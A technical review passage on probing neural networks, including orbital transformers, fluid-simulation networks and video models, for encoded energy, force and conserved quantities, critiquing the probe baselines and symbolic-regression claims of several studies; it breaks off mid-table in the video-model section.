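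This is because the training objective rewards codes that predict later codes, and a smooth, invertible change of coordinates keeps all the information needed for prediction. *Identify then Realize* proves that, under conditions that include a sufficiently informative history of observations, the encoder recovers the physical state up to such a change. The result does not favour straight coordinates over curved ones, and Martini and colleagues make the same point about their own objective. A linear probe's score for a model of this type therefore partly reflects which of many equally predictive coordinate systems the training happened to reach.

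Probing the encoder's input helps show what the encoder added. For video, a separately trained image compressor first reduces each frame to one number. A linear probe on that number recovered the position with R² = 0.99 for the pendulum and 0.88 for the Duffing oscillator, so the position was already easy to read before the recurrent encoder ran. The encoder still had to supply the velocity, which one frame does not contain.

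A model can encode the state and still forecast badly. *Identify then Realize* also trained a version that learned the encoder and the energy-based equations together. On pendulum video, its codes kept substantial information about the state, but its forecasts 30 and 50 steps ahead were worse than guessing the mean. On the same videos, the unconstrained first-stage model, which uses an encoder and an ordinary differential equation, was enough for good forecasts, scoring 0.996 at 50 steps. The two-stage version, which adds energy structure, scored slightly lower at 0.977.

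Nonlinear probes normally recover energy better than linear ones, because energy is a nonlinear function of the angle θ and angular velocity ω, even if a model encodes these as two separate coordinates. It would be more informative if a linear probe recovered energy much better from the trained model than from the input or an untrained network, because that would mean the model had learned to compute the squared terms in the energy.

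### Energy supplied by the design

LeHami contains a function that behaves like an energy. Its predictor learns a single number H(q, p) and moves the code forward by Hamilton's equations,

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p,  dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

Along an exact solution, the changes in H due to q and to p cancel, so H stays constant. Yalovetzky and colleagues plotted 60 rollouts for the frictionless pendulum and found that each stayed on its own closed curve of constant H, much as a real pendulum stays on a curve of constant energy.

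However, the constancy of H is weak evidence of learning. The equations conserve H whatever function the network has learned, and the numerical method used for each step keeps it nearly constant if the steps are small enough. H would also stay nearly constant for a network with random weights. Training could make H agree with the physical energy, but Yalovetzky and colleagues do not claim that it did, and they report that H did not match the physical energy for two bodies in orbit.

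A test of that agreement would have to control for rod length and mass, which vary among the driven pendulums and are visible in every frame. A linear probe recovered each with R² = 0.999. About 85% of the variance in q came from differences between episode averages, which encode length and mass, and only 15% came from motion within an episode. A pendulum's energy in joules depends on its length and mass, so an energy probe could get a good part of its score from those two values alone. Comparing energies only among pendulums of the same length and mass would remove that advantage.

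In the spring experiments, the built-in Hamiltonian structure made predictions more accurate. Yalovetzky and colleagues kept the encoder and the code fixed and replaced the Hamiltonian step with an ordinary network or a transformer. After 50 steps on a mass–spring system, positions read from these two models still correlated with the true ones at 0.95 and 0.98, but they varied too little, as if the spring were losing energy. The average position errors were 0.22 and 0.16, compared with 0.07 for the Hamiltonian step. All three models started from the same position and velocity information, so the difference came from how they advanced it in time.

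A model can have low error and little shrinkage in its rollouts even without built-in conservation. The version of LeWorldModel with an unrestricted three-frame encoder learned its whole code from data and had no Hamiltonian step, but its error on the same system was only 0.016 and its rollouts barely shrank.

### Looking for energy in a language model

It would be hard to establish that a model with no built-in physical structure encodes energy, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a researcher gives a general language model the past motion of three masses joined by springs, as a list of numbers, and has it continue the sequence. The researcher then searches the model's hidden states for coordinates that correlate with the system's energy, and finds that the correlations are strongest in the middle layers and grow as the prompt covers a longer stretch of motion.

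Accurate forecasts would not require the energy here. If a single mass hangs on an ideal spring with frequency ω₀ and the measurements are Δt apart, its next position is

x(t + Δt) = 2 cos(ω₀Δt) · x(t) − x(t − Δt).

Three masses on ideal springs have three frequencies, so a fixed weighted sum of one mass's last six positions gives its next position. The weights depend on the masses and springs but not on the energy. Doubling all the past positions quadruples the energy but only doubles the predicted position. An energy signal in the language model would therefore be interesting partly because energy is of little use for predicting how the springs move. A pendulum is different because its period depends on its energy.

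The size of the correlations would mean little if each were the highest among thousands of coordinates, measured on only a few trajectories. In the earlier calculation, the highest correlation among 5,120 coordinates on 20 trajectories was 0.74 by chance alone. Choosing the coordinate on some trajectories and measuring its correlation on others would remove this selection bias.

A random baseline can also correct for the search, but for total energy it must use one random number per trajectory, just as shuffled labels must stay constant within a trajectory. Drawing a new number at every time step would make the highest correlation found by chance far too low. Kinetic and potential energy change during the motion, so a better baseline for them would use the whole energy curve from another trajectory.

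A peak in the middle layers is harder to explain by chance than large correlations are, because unrelated coordinates should correlate about equally well in every layer. But neighbouring layers are not independent tests. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector it received, so a coordinate that correlates by chance can persist through several layers and produce a smooth rise and fall. Repeating the search on new trajectories would show whether the peak stays in the same place.

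If the correlation with energy grows with context, a simpler explanation may be that the model tracks how widely the numbers in its prompt vary. For a mass on an ideal spring of stiffness k, the average of x² over a full cycle equals E/k. For several masses on ideal springs that vibrate without drifting, the total energy is the long-run average of the sum of k·s² over the springs, where s is how far each spring is stretched. A running measure of spread would therefore correlate with energy, and the correlation would improve as the prompt covered more of the motion. A language model could compute such a measure for any list of numbers, even one that doesn't describe a physical system. One control would be to shuffle the positions, which preserves their spread but destroys the dynamics. If the correlation with energy survived, it would depend little on the model's forecast of the motion.

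The researcher could also use gradient attribution to estimate how much each hidden coordinate contributes to the forecast. This method computes the estimate from the slope of the output, meaning how much the output would respond to a very small change in that coordinate. It goes further than a correlation, since a coordinate can follow the energy closely without affecting the output. The researcher could, for example, compare the attributions for valid and failed forecasts.

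The interpretation of that comparison depends on how the forecasts fail. Some may collapse to a constant, and repeating one number is a different task from continuing an oscillation. Coordinates that carry the amplitude, the frequency or the latest change in position could therefore contribute differently in the two cases, whether or not they relate to energy. Comparing accurate forecasts with forecasts that keep oscillating at the wrong energy would be a much more specific test. Gradients also describe only small changes around the current activations, so they can misestimate the effect of a large change, and attribution cannot replace an intervention on the energy signal itself.

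## What do transformers trained on planetary orbits encode?

Researchers disagree about whether a transformer that predicts planetary orbits accurately also encodes Newton's law of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model receives past positions, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 bins, and predicts the next position. Its predictions on new systems reached an R² above 0.9999, but Vafa and colleagues concluded that it had not learned Newtonian mechanics.

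### Fine-tuning and a frozen probe give opposite answers

Vafa and colleagues retrained the whole network to output gravitational force, using the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system. They supplied the true force at 1% of the positions, at most ten labels per orbit, and the network predicted the remaining forces poorly. A nearest-neighbour method given the true state did well with labels chosen the same way.

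In a larger run, they retrained the network on the strength of the force in 9,000 two-body systems. They then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of the network's predictions. Each sample gave a different formula, including cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), where m₁ is the planet's mass. None resembled Newton's law, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₂ is the star's mass and r is the distance between them.

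Internò and colleagues replied that retraining had damaged the encoding it was meant to measure. They repeated the solar-system experiment and compared several ways of reading force, on 50 test sets outside the training range:

| Readout | Correlation with true force | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw input | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on frozen model | 0.91 | 24.5% |
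| Small network on frozen model | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Last layer retrained | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Whole model retrained | 0.05 | 81.5% |

Retraining changed the deeper layers most. A similarity score between the old and new activations fell below 0.2 in those layers but stayed near 1 in the early layers. Among the neurons whose weights changed most, the highest correlations with speed and with distance from the star each fell by about 0.15. The encoding of mass was unaffected. Internò and colleagues blame the retraining data, in which the star's mass is always 1 solar mass, whereas it ranged from 0.5 to 5 in the original training data. They argue that such narrow data let the network discard speed and distance and rely on shortcuts.

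### Does the single star mass explain the failure?

The narrow data may well have caused the damage, but a constant star mass is an odd explanation for it. If the star's mass never changes, the force per unit of planet mass depends only on the planet's position, so distance should matter more. Yet the network retained mass, even though it could have done without the star's mass.

The scaling of the labels is a better explanation. Vafa and colleagues divided the forces in each orbit by the largest force in that orbit. Planetary orbits are nearly circular, so Earth's scaled force stays between 0.94 and 1, and only Mercury's and Mars's fall below 0.75. A network can fit most of these labels by predicting a force of 1 toward the sun, whatever the distance.

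Neither explanation accounts for the strange formulas, because those came from the run with star masses varying from 0.5 to 5. In that run, the network needs the planet's mass to predict the force, which is proportional to it, but a light planet's path reveals almost nothing about its mass. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two labels from every test orbit. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. Symbolic regression again returned a nonsensical law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, so the missing planet mass is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

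The contrast between 0.91 and 0.05 reflects a difference in training data as well as the choice between freezing and retraining. Internò and colleagues fitted the probe to 10,000 examples from the original training distribution, whereas the retrained model was trained on a few dozen labels from eight orbits. Fitting the probe to those same labels would separate the effect of retraining from the effect of the data.

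### How much does a correlation of 0.91 show?

Choosing the layer on the test sets probably raised the 0.91 slightly. The raw-input baseline is also weak, because a linear probe on coordinates cannot fit a nonlinear function such as force. A small network given position and star mass could compute the force per unit of planet mass. The probe on the frozen model also performed unevenly on the real planets, with a correlation of about 0.4 for Venus and 0.8 for Uranus, where the error was about 70%.

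Internò and colleagues also used symbolic regression on the probe's output and reported that it recovered the inverse-square law. Their best formula is 0.1/r² plus a sine term that they label residual noise. At r = 5 the inverse-square part is only 0.004, so a small sine term could outweigh it. The inverse-square part also contains neither mass. Their simplest formula, 1/(1/r + 1.16), gives a force that grows with distance, from 0.46 at r = 1 to 0.79 at r = 10. These formulas are weak evidence for Newton's law, although the probe's correlation shows that the activations carry a good deal of information about force.

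It remains unclear whether the model uses that information. Vafa and colleagues distrust ordinary probes because probing cannot show this, so they instead tested what the model learns from a few examples. If force were a prominent variable in the network, a few labels should be enough to find it. A probe that needs thousands of labels may be computing the force from scattered information about position and mass.

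But a probe trained on few labels can fail even if the model encodes force. A linear probe on this model has 768 weights for each component of the force, far more than a few dozen labels can determine. Plotting the frozen probe's score against the number of labels would be more informative than either result alone.

Even if a probe recovered the force perfectly, that would be little evidence that the transformer encodes conserved quantities. Force is not conserved on an eccentric orbit, and at an eccentricity of 0.5 it is nine times stronger at the closest point than at the farthest. For a given star and planet, force also depends only on position, whereas energy and angular momentum depend on velocity too.

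### Short contexts favour force, long contexts favour conserved quantities

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the original failure to training choices. They examined Vafa and colleagues' released model, starting with the vectors that represent the coordinate bins. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. They argue that a network that represents position this poorly cannot compute distances or forces. However, the probe used only the input vectors. Later layers could still combine them into an accurate position, and the model's predictions suggest that they do.

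Liu and colleagues then trained smaller transformers on continuous coordinates, with a star of fixed mass and units in which GM = 1. They added noise to the input positions during training, because without it small errors accumulated and the predicted planet often fell into the star or flew away. They also varied the context length, the number of past positions available to the model.

With two positions, a linear probe recovered force with R² of about 0.999, compared with about 0.9 for a context of 100. The reason is easy to see from a standard formula for short time steps,

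r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − Δt² · r(t)/|r(t)|³,

where r is now the position vector. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. A model with only two positions has to learn that pull or something equivalent. With 100 positions, it can instead work out the shape of the orbit and continue along it.

The probe results support this account. Linear probes recovered the semi-major axis a, the semi-minor axis b and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector with R² of about 0.998 at a context length of 100, compared with about 0.9 at a context length of two. The Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector points towards the planet's closest approach, and its length gives the eccentricity. The long-context models also predicted more accurately.

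Liu and colleagues call the long-context model Keplerian and consider it a curve-fitter that missed the underlying law. It is the more interesting model for studying conserved quantities because an orbit's shape and orientation stay constant while the force keeps changing. With GM = 1, the energy per unit mass is −1/(2a) and the size of the angular momentum is b/√a. These scores are therefore the orbital results closest to direct probes of energy and angular momentum.

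Energy is proportional to 1/a, where a is the semi-major axis, so predicting a is not quite the same as predicting energy. Liu and colleagues sampled a uniformly from 0.5 to 2, and over that range a linear function of a explains only 88% of the variance in energy. Their layer-by-layer tests include 1/a, but their headline scores are for a itself. All the scores come from the best of many layers. Comparing with an untrained model matters particularly for force, because force in this dataset is a fixed function of the latest input position.

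The two-position recipe also depends on the star's mass being fixed. Two positions give a planet's location and approximate velocity, but not how strongly the star pulls on it. When the star's mass varies, as in the systems of Vafa and colleagues, a model needs at least a third position to infer the pull from how the path bends.

### Better forces with worse conservation

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (November 2026), Christou, Kar and colleagues measured force and conservation in the same models. They used 100,000 orbits to train transformers about the same size as the disputed one. The plain version predicts positions. A relative version predicts movement relative to the star, and a pairwise version adds a component that uses the distances and relative motion between bodies. Some versions also had a temporal objective, which trains the hidden state to change predictably as the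 planet moves.

The table gives the squared position error over 128 predicted steps, the average drift in angular momentum as a fraction of a fixed scale for each orbit, and the agreement between predicted and true force directions after retraining on 25 labels per orbit, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Model | Position error (AU²) | Angular-momentum drift | Force-direction agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
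| Plain | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Plain, trained on angular momentum | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Relative | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Relative, temporal | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Pairwise | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Pairwise, temporal | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.29 |

The model with the best force directions drifts more than the relative model it builds on, and the model with the most accurate forecasts has the worst force directions. Success on one measure is therefore a poor predictor of success on the others.

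Christou and colleagues also fitted linear probes for acceleration to the frozen relative and pairwise models. The probes' normalised errors were about 0.99, barely better than the score of 1 for predicting zero acceleration everywhere, and their direction agreement was about 0.2. This shows that a transformer can forecast orbits fairly well without making acceleration linearly decodable. It does not refute the 0.91 reported by Internò and colleagues, because Christou and colleagues trained their models on far fewer orbits and did not probe the plain version.

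The force column warrants caution because it comes from one training run per model and the test stars are about 100 times heavier than the heaviest in the training data, so planets at the same distance move ten times faster. Direction scores can also mislead. In a separate check on one elongated orbit, models trained to predict force scored 0.373, while a constant arrow used in place of their predictions scored 0.388.

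Some of the drift may come from rounding positions to bins. If a star and planet have a combined mass of 0.01 solar masses and are 16 AU apart, the planet moves about 0.003 AU between frames at the finer time step, a fifth of a bin. Even if a forecast chose the correct bin every time, the velocities computed from it would be zero in many frames and far too large in others. The right baseline is therefore the drift of the true orbit after the same rounding.

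Christou and colleagues trained one version of the model with an added readout that had to output angular momentum from the hidden state, and removed the readout when forecasting. Over five training runs, this version had a median position error of 0.13, compared with 0.18 for the plain model. Training on a quantity that is not conserved gave a median of 0.25, but training on angular momentum gave a lower error in only three of the five runs. When the plain and angular-momentum models both received velocities and masses as inputs, training on angular momentum still lowered the average position error. However, the average relative drift rose from 0.66 to 15.1, so the forecasts did not conserve angular momentum even though the model had been trained to output it.

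### Probes that could settle the dispute

The most useful experiment would compare a frozen probe with full retraining on the model of Vafa and colleagues, using identical labels. Both methods would need to be tested on the narrow solar-system data and on varied systems, with anywhere from ten to thousands of labels. If the frozen probe succeeded wherever retraining failed, the criticism that retraining destroys the encoding would be correct. If both failed with few labels and succeeded with many, the dispute would largely be about sample size. Probing an untrained copy of the network, and training a small network to predict the labels from raw positions, would show how much of any success came from training the original model.

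The same model also needs direct probes for energy and angular momentum, both per unit of planet mass because the planet's own mass is nearly invisible in its path:

E = ½v² − GM/r = −GM/(2a),  L = xv_y − yv_x, with |L| = √(GMa(1 − e²)),

where v is the speed, M the star's mass and e the eccentricity. Star masses should vary independently of orbit size, so that a probe cannot obtain the energy from a alone.

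Testing a probe for angular momentum requires more elongated orbits than the original data usually provide. The average eccentricity in those data is about 0.22, where the factor √(1 − e²) in |L| is 0.975. A probe that recovered only the star's mass and the orbit's size would get |L| right to within about 3% on a typical orbit. At an eccentricity of 0.8, the factor is 0.6 and the same probe would overestimate |L| by two thirds. Including orbits in both directions would also test the sign of L.

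The probe's output should also stay steady throughout an orbit. At an eccentricity of 0.6, a planet's distance and speed each vary by a factor of four within each orbit. The output of a probe that tracked distance or speed would therefore rise and fall, even if its average over each orbit matched the true energy or angular momentum.

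## What can be read from models of fluid flow?

A fluid's energy is a total over everything in its container, whereas a planet's energy depends on its position and velocity. A fluid's state consists of fields, such as density, pressure and velocity, that have a value at every point. A simulation stores these values in thousands or millions of grid cells. Internò and colleagues probed networks trained on three such simulations and reported correlations of up to 0.91 with the fluid's internal energy, the energy of its molecules' random motion. However, none of the three fluids conserves this energy, which is a simple sum of pressures that the networks receive as input.

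### Conservation over a whole domain

If q is the amount of something per unit volume, its total over the domain is Q = ∫ q dV. The equation for q usually has the form

∂q/∂t + ∇·F = S,

where the flux F describes how q moves from place to place and the source S describes how q appears or disappears on the spot. Adding this up over the domain gives

dQ/dt = −(net flow out through the boundary) + ∫ S dV.

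Movement between neighbouring cells doesn't change the total Q, because whatever leaves one cell enters the next. Q therefore stays constant if there is no net flow through the boundary and the sources add up to zero. With periodic boundaries, fluid that leaves on one side re-enters on the other, so only the sources can change Q.

For mass, q is the density ρ. For momentum it is ρv, where v is the velocity, and for the energy of a gas it is ½ρv² + ρu, where u is the internal energy per unit mass. The internal energy can change even in a sealed box, because compression turns motion into heat and expansion turns heat back into motion. Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, also turns motion into heat. In a periodic box, viscosity lowers the kinetic energy but doesn't change the total momentum or total energy. Radiative cooling removes energy but not mass. An open boundary can change the total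 mass, momentum and energy.

Fluids that flow in two dimensions have a further quantity, enstrophy, which measures how much the fluid swirls. The local rate of rotation, or vorticity, is ζ = ∂v_y/∂x − ∂v_x/∂y, and the enstrophy is Z = ½∫ζ² dA. For an incompressible fluid of density 1 in a periodic box, the kinetic energy K and the enstrophy obey

dK/dt = −2νZ,  dZ/dt = −ν∫|∇ζ|² dA,

where ν is the viscosity. Without viscosity, both stay constant. In three dimensions the flow can stretch a vortex, which makes it thinner and faster, so enstrophy can grow even without viscosity.

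Viscosity breaks these laws faster when the swirls are smaller. *Periodic shear flow*, a dataset from the research collaboration Polymathic AI, which publishes simulations for machine learning, contains 1,120 flows with viscosities from 0.0001 down to 0.000002. Each lasts 20 time units. Over that time, a smooth sideways flow that varies as a sine wave of length 1 would lose about 15% of its kinetic energy at the highest viscosity, but only 0.3% at the lowest. A wave of length 0.1 would lose nearly all of its kinetic energy at the highest viscosity and 27% at the lowest. Enstrophy usually falls faster than kinetic energy because it gives more weight to small swirls. At low viscosity, a probe for kinetic energy in these flows would test for a nearly conserved quantity.

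### What the datasets conserve

The three datasets that Internò and colleagues used come from the same collection as the shear flows, *The Well* (Ohana, McCabe and colleagues, 2024), which contains 15 terabytes of simulations covering 16 kinds of physical system. The table shows what happens to each total.

| Dataset | Mass | Momentum | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shear flow | Constant, but the same in every run | Constant | Viscosity reduces kinetic energy and enstrophy |
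| Turbulent layer | Changes as gas crosses the top and bottom | Changes as gas crosses the top and bottom | Cooling and open boundaries change it |
| Red supergiant | Falls from about 14 solar masses at set-up to 12.9 | Gravity and radiation change it | Radiation, gravity and heat from the core change it |
| Supernova | Constant unless gas leaves the box | Constant unless gas leaves, if all the gravity comes from the gas | Radiation changes it |

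Polymathic AI's *Turbulent Radiative Layer* simulates hot, thin gas sliding over cold, dense gas. Heating balances cooling in each layer, but not in the gas that forms where they mix, which loses energy quickly. Polymathic AI's *Red Supergiant Convective Envelope* simulates the churning outer layers of a giant star, heated from below at a fixed rate. Polymathic AI's *Supernova Explosion in a Turbulent Interstellar Medium in Galaxies* follows a blast wave through a cloud of cool gas. According to its notes, thermal energy and momentum are "not necessarily conserved". Momentum here presumably means the blast's outward push, which grows as hot gas expands, rather than the vector total in the table, in which pushes in opposite directions cancel.

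Internò and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether the networks had learned the conservation of total internal energy. Their tests can't show this, because internal energy changes in all of these datasets. The tests can show only whether a changing total can be decoded.

A better candidate from the same collection is Ohana and colleagues' set of 10,000 simulations of a compressible gas without viscosity, in which regions that start in different conditions collide and produce shock waves. In the runs with periodic boundaries, the equations conserve total mass, momentum and energy even when shocks form. Probes for these totals would need a carefully matched input baseline, because total mass can be computed from the input by summing the density over all the cells.

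### How the probe reads a whole fluid

Internò and colleagues trained four kinds of network to predict the next snapshot of each simulation. A U-Net shrinks the grid in stages to a coarse summary, called the bottleneck, and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail past the bottleneck. A ConvNeXt U-Net is a modernised version of the U-Net. A Fourier neural operator (FNO) breaks the fields into waves and learns how to change the strength of each wave. A TFNO is an FNO that stores its learned weights in a compressed form.

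They froze the networks and took the hidden states from the bottleneck of each U-Net and from the last Fourier block of each FNO and TFNO. Their probe, a 1×1 convolution, applies the same weights w and offset b at every location c and adds up the results:

predicted energy = Σ_c (w·h_c + b) ΔV,

where h_c is the hidden state at that location and ΔV is the volume of a cell. Internò and colleagues intended this design to force the probe to predict the energy at each location from the hidden state there. But the labels specify only the total. If every cell has the same volume, the sum depends only on w·Σh_c, so the probe receives nothing more than each channel's average over the domain. The local predictions can be wrong everywhere as long as they add up to the right total.

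The table gives each network's error in predicting the next snapshot and the probe's average percentage error in reading the energy.

| Network | Turbulent layer: prediction error | Turbulent layer: probe error | Supergiant: prediction error | Supergiant: probe error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt U-Net | 0.20 | 37% | 0.02 | 18% |
| U-Net | 0.26 | 42% | 0.09 | 26% |
| FNO | 0.49 | 76% | 0.05 | 95% |
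| TFNO | 0.58 | 90% | 0.04 | 93% |

The ConvNeXt U-Net gave the main correlations, 0.83 for the turbulent layer and 0.91 for the supergiant. On the supernova, the prediction errors were between 0.30 and 0.40, and the probe's correlation with the energy was about 0.2 or less for every network.

Internò and colleagues conclude that energy becomes linearly decodable when a network predicts well. The results for the turbulent layer fit this conclusion, but those for the supergiant do not. On the supergiant, the plain U-Net had the worst prediction error but the second-best probe, while the FNO and TFNO predicted better but their probes were off by more than 90%. The U-Nets have the better probes in both datasets, so the type of network, or the layer the researchers chose to probe in each type, could explain the pattern as well as prediction quality.

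Ohana and colleagues trained the same four types of network for up to 12 hours each on a single graphics processor. On the supergiant, their FNO had the lowest error, 0.027, and their ConvNeXt U-Net had the highest, 0.080. Probing those networks too would help separate the two explanations, because the one based on network type and the one based on prediction error would no longer imply that the same model should do best.

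### What the error bound guarantees

Internò and colleagues support their conclusion with a mathematical bound. Let x be the state of the fluid, s = Φ(x) the quantity of interest and Δs its change over one time step. For a suitable fixed set of weights W applied to the hidden state h, they derive

mean of ‖Wh − Δs‖² ≤ C₁ε + C₂K²Var(x) + O(Δt⁴).

The left side is the probe's mean squared error. The first term on the right contains ε, the network's own mean squared prediction error, because errors in the network's predictions carry over to the probe. The constant C₁ depends on how steeply Φ can rise. In the next term, K measures how much the gradient of Φ varies between states, and Var(x) measures how widely the states are spread. A linear probe uses one average gradient everywhere, so it makes larger errors when the true gradient varies. C₂ depends on how far the state moves in one step. The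 last term covers the error from treating the motion over a short time Δt as a straight line.

The bound is uninformative for a conserved quantity. Δs is always zero, so a probe with all its weights set to zero has no error, whatever the network has learned. The bound also concerns changes in a quantity, whereas the fluid tests probe for the total energy itself. A network could encode how the energy is about to change without encoding how much there is.

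The derivation also assumes that the network's predicted change is an approximately linear function of the probed layer. This is doubtful for a U-Net, because shortcuts carry information past the bottleneck and many nonlinear layers follow it. The bound sets only an upper limit on the probe's error, so a large ε does not imply that the probe will fail.

### Pressure is already in the input

The turbulent layer is the gas used earlier as an example of a mismatched input baseline. Its internal energy is 1.5 times the total pressure P, so a probe of the same form would be nearly exact on the raw input.

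The reported baseline has a separate weight for every variable in every cell, which makes 65,536 weights on the 128 × 128 grid that Internò and colleagues list. The nine runs they set aside for fitting probes supply 909 snapshots, many very similar. The baseline's low score therefore mostly shows how hard it is to fit so many weights to so little data. The probe's 37% error, when compared with a plain sum of the pressures, suggests that energy is harder to read at the bottleneck than at the input.

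Internò and colleagues also ran symbolic regression on the probe's output and obtained E ≈ 1.48P, within 2% of the correct factor of 1.5. If the probe followed this formula, its errors would be close to 1%. The formula fits the true energy much better than it fits the probe's output, so it is weak evidence that the hidden state contains the law.

Another of their probes used separate weights for each time step and reached a higher correlation, 0.88. They attribute the gain to avoiding the curvature term in the bound. But total pressure has the same gradient in every state, so K is zero and there is no curvature to avoid. A simpler explanation is that a probe fitted separately at each time step can learn the average energy at that time. If energy declines during a run, it can be partly predicted from the time alone, and a baseline using only the time would show how well.

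The test conditions were also less novel than they appear. Internò and colleagues describe nine test cases with unseen cooling rates. According to Polymathic AI, the dataset has 90 runs, ten for each of nine cooling times. The networks were trained on 72 runs and the probes were fitted on nine more. Eight cooling times supply only 80 runs, so those 81 runs must include all nine cooling times. If the test cases are the remaining nine runs, none has a cooling time that was new to both the network and the probe. In that case, the test measures performance on new random starting conditions, which is useful but much less demanding.

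### Three stretches of one star

The supergiant's correlation of 0.91 comes from three held-out cases. The 29 trajectories in the dataset are consecutive pieces of one simulation of one star, as Polymathic AI explains, although Internò and colleagues call the three cases distinct phases of stellar evolution. The simulation covers 5,766 days, or about 16 years, so each piece lasts about 200 days. The researchers used 23 pieces for training and three for fitting probes, so at least one of the three test pieces must begin or end about two days from one of those. If they chose the pieces at random, all three probably do.

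The three test pieces contain 300 snapshots but provide far fewer than 300 independent points. There are probably more than three, but with only three, a correlation of 0.91 or higher would arise by chance about one time in seven. Testing on a single star also can't show whether the probe would work on another.

In this case too, the internal energy per unit volume is 3P/2, so the probe can work it out from the pressure without the density. Internò and colleagues argue that the probe needs both, and that this makes the case harder than the turbulent layer. A matched input baseline would need only the pressure and the volume of each cell. It would need the volumes because the grid cells grow with distance from the star's centre, and the outermost have about 11,000 times the volume of the innermost. If the probe added up its outputs without these volumes, it would compute a different total.

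Symbolic regression on this probe gave E ≈ 1.45P + 0.42ρv_r², where v_r is the speed towards or away from the centre. Internò and colleagues interpret the second term as a correction for kinetic energy, and note that it has the right units. But internal energy excludes kinetic energy by definition, so the term should not be there. The formula resembles the total gas energy, 1.5P + ½ρv², which the dataset also supplies as a field. The researchers may have computed their labels from that field, or the term may reflect a correlation between the star's heat and its motion.

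### Why retraining succeeded on the supernova

On the supernova, the frozen probe had an average error of 140%. Retraining the last layer reduced this to 65%, and retraining the whole network reduced it to 18% and raised the correlation to 0.71. Internò and colleagues argue that retraining taught the network a new task, so the 18% error is not evidence of what it had learned before. This is reasonable, because a network that receives pressure and is given energy labels can learn to add up the pressures. Training a randomly initialised copy on the same labels would test their argument directly. The 18% error also had a large reported spread of 18.5 percentage points.

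The failure of the frozen probe is harder to interpret. Internò and colleagues attribute it to the network's representation collapsing, but the U-Net's skip connections could carry the pressure past the layer they probed. Polymathic AI notes that the physical quantities in these simulations span seven orders of magnitude. A small, very hot region can hold most of the heat, and if the network compresses such large values, a probe that can only add up activations with fixed weights would fail.

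The test cases are also unclear. Internò and colleagues describe a collapsing star with nuclear burning, an energy taken from lookup tables, and 27 new combinations of gas density and metallicity (the share of elements heavier than helium). But the dataset with the same number of runs, 740, contains blasts in an ideal gas with one starting density and one metallicity. Their appendix also swaps the equations for the supernova and the supergiant, so the description is probably mistaken.

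If the runs did share the same starting conditions, the age of the blast could largely determine the label. Each explosion adds 10⁵¹ erg of heat, while the surrounding gas initially holds less than 1% of that. All the runs would therefore begin with nearly the same internal energy and lose it at similar rates. A retrained network could predict the label well from how far the blast had spread, without adding up any energy.

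In the other two fluids, retraining did little harm. On the turbulent layer, the fully retrained network had a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.83 for the frozen probe. On the supergiant, its average error was 21%, compared with 18% for the probe. Retraining therefore does not always cause the damage that Internò and colleagues found in the orbital transformer.

### Searching for features in a foundation model

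A probe begins with a quantity the researcher has chosen, while a sparse autoencoder is used to find recurring patterns without labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers try to work out what it represents from the inputs that activate it.

One study applied this method to Walrus, a foundation model trained to predict many kinds of physical simulation. The researchers examined shear flow and used enstrophy to rank more than 20,000 features. They found recognisable structure only intermittently, and it did not match the standard ways physicists break down a flow, such as separating it into waves of different lengths.

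This is some evidence that Walrus does not organise its hidden states the way a fluids textbook would, but it does not show that enstrophy is missing from them. A sparse autoencoder works best for things present in some states and absent from others, such as a vortex in one corner. Enstrophy has a value in every state and sums contributions from the whole domain, so many features could each carry a small part of it. A linear probe on all the features together would test this directly.

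The ranking also needs to be checked on new simulations. Total enstrophy changes slowly at low viscosity, so each simulation provides little more than one independent label. With few simulations, the best of 20,000 unrelated features could correlate strongly with enstrophy by chance, as in the earlier example with 5,120 coordinates. A top feature is worth interpreting only if it stays near the top on the new simulations.

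## Can momentum and energy be read from video models?

Probes recover speed very accurately from large video models, and they score nearly as well for momentum and kinetic energy. But the momentum scores are hard to interpret, because a network that separately encodes how big a ball looks and how fast it moves would produce almost the same scores.

A model trained on video has to infer velocity by comparing frames, and mass is harder to infer. Two balls that look the same but differ in density can roll across a floor in the same way, so the video does not reveal which has more momentum. Sliding them down a ramp doesn't help either. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) notes that an object sliding down a slope of angle θ accelerates at g(sin θ − μ cos θ), where μ is the friction coefficient, whatever its mass. Mass affects the motion when objects push on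 each other or on a spring. Otherwise, a model can only estimate it from appearance. The video model in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) seems to do this. In a few test scenes, it predicted that a heavier object would push a lighter one along, but that a lighter object would come to rest against a heavier one.

### Three video generators

Kneifl and colleagues ran the most detailed test, on Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. These diffusion models generate a video by removing noise step by step, and in this test the researchers gave them the first frame. They simulated 200 clips for each of three scenarios: a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball flying under gravity so weak (0.14 to 0.26 m/s²) that it never lands during the clip.

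They compressed each clip, mixed it with noise and passed it through the network once. They then fitted ridge probes to the activations, with whole videos held out. The table gives R² when signal and noise are equally strong. Each score is an average over ten layers, so it is not inflated by choosing the best layer. The brackets show the gain over the input baseline.

| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
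|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling: speed | 0.98 (+0.14) | 0.98 (+0.13) | 0.91 (+0.13) |
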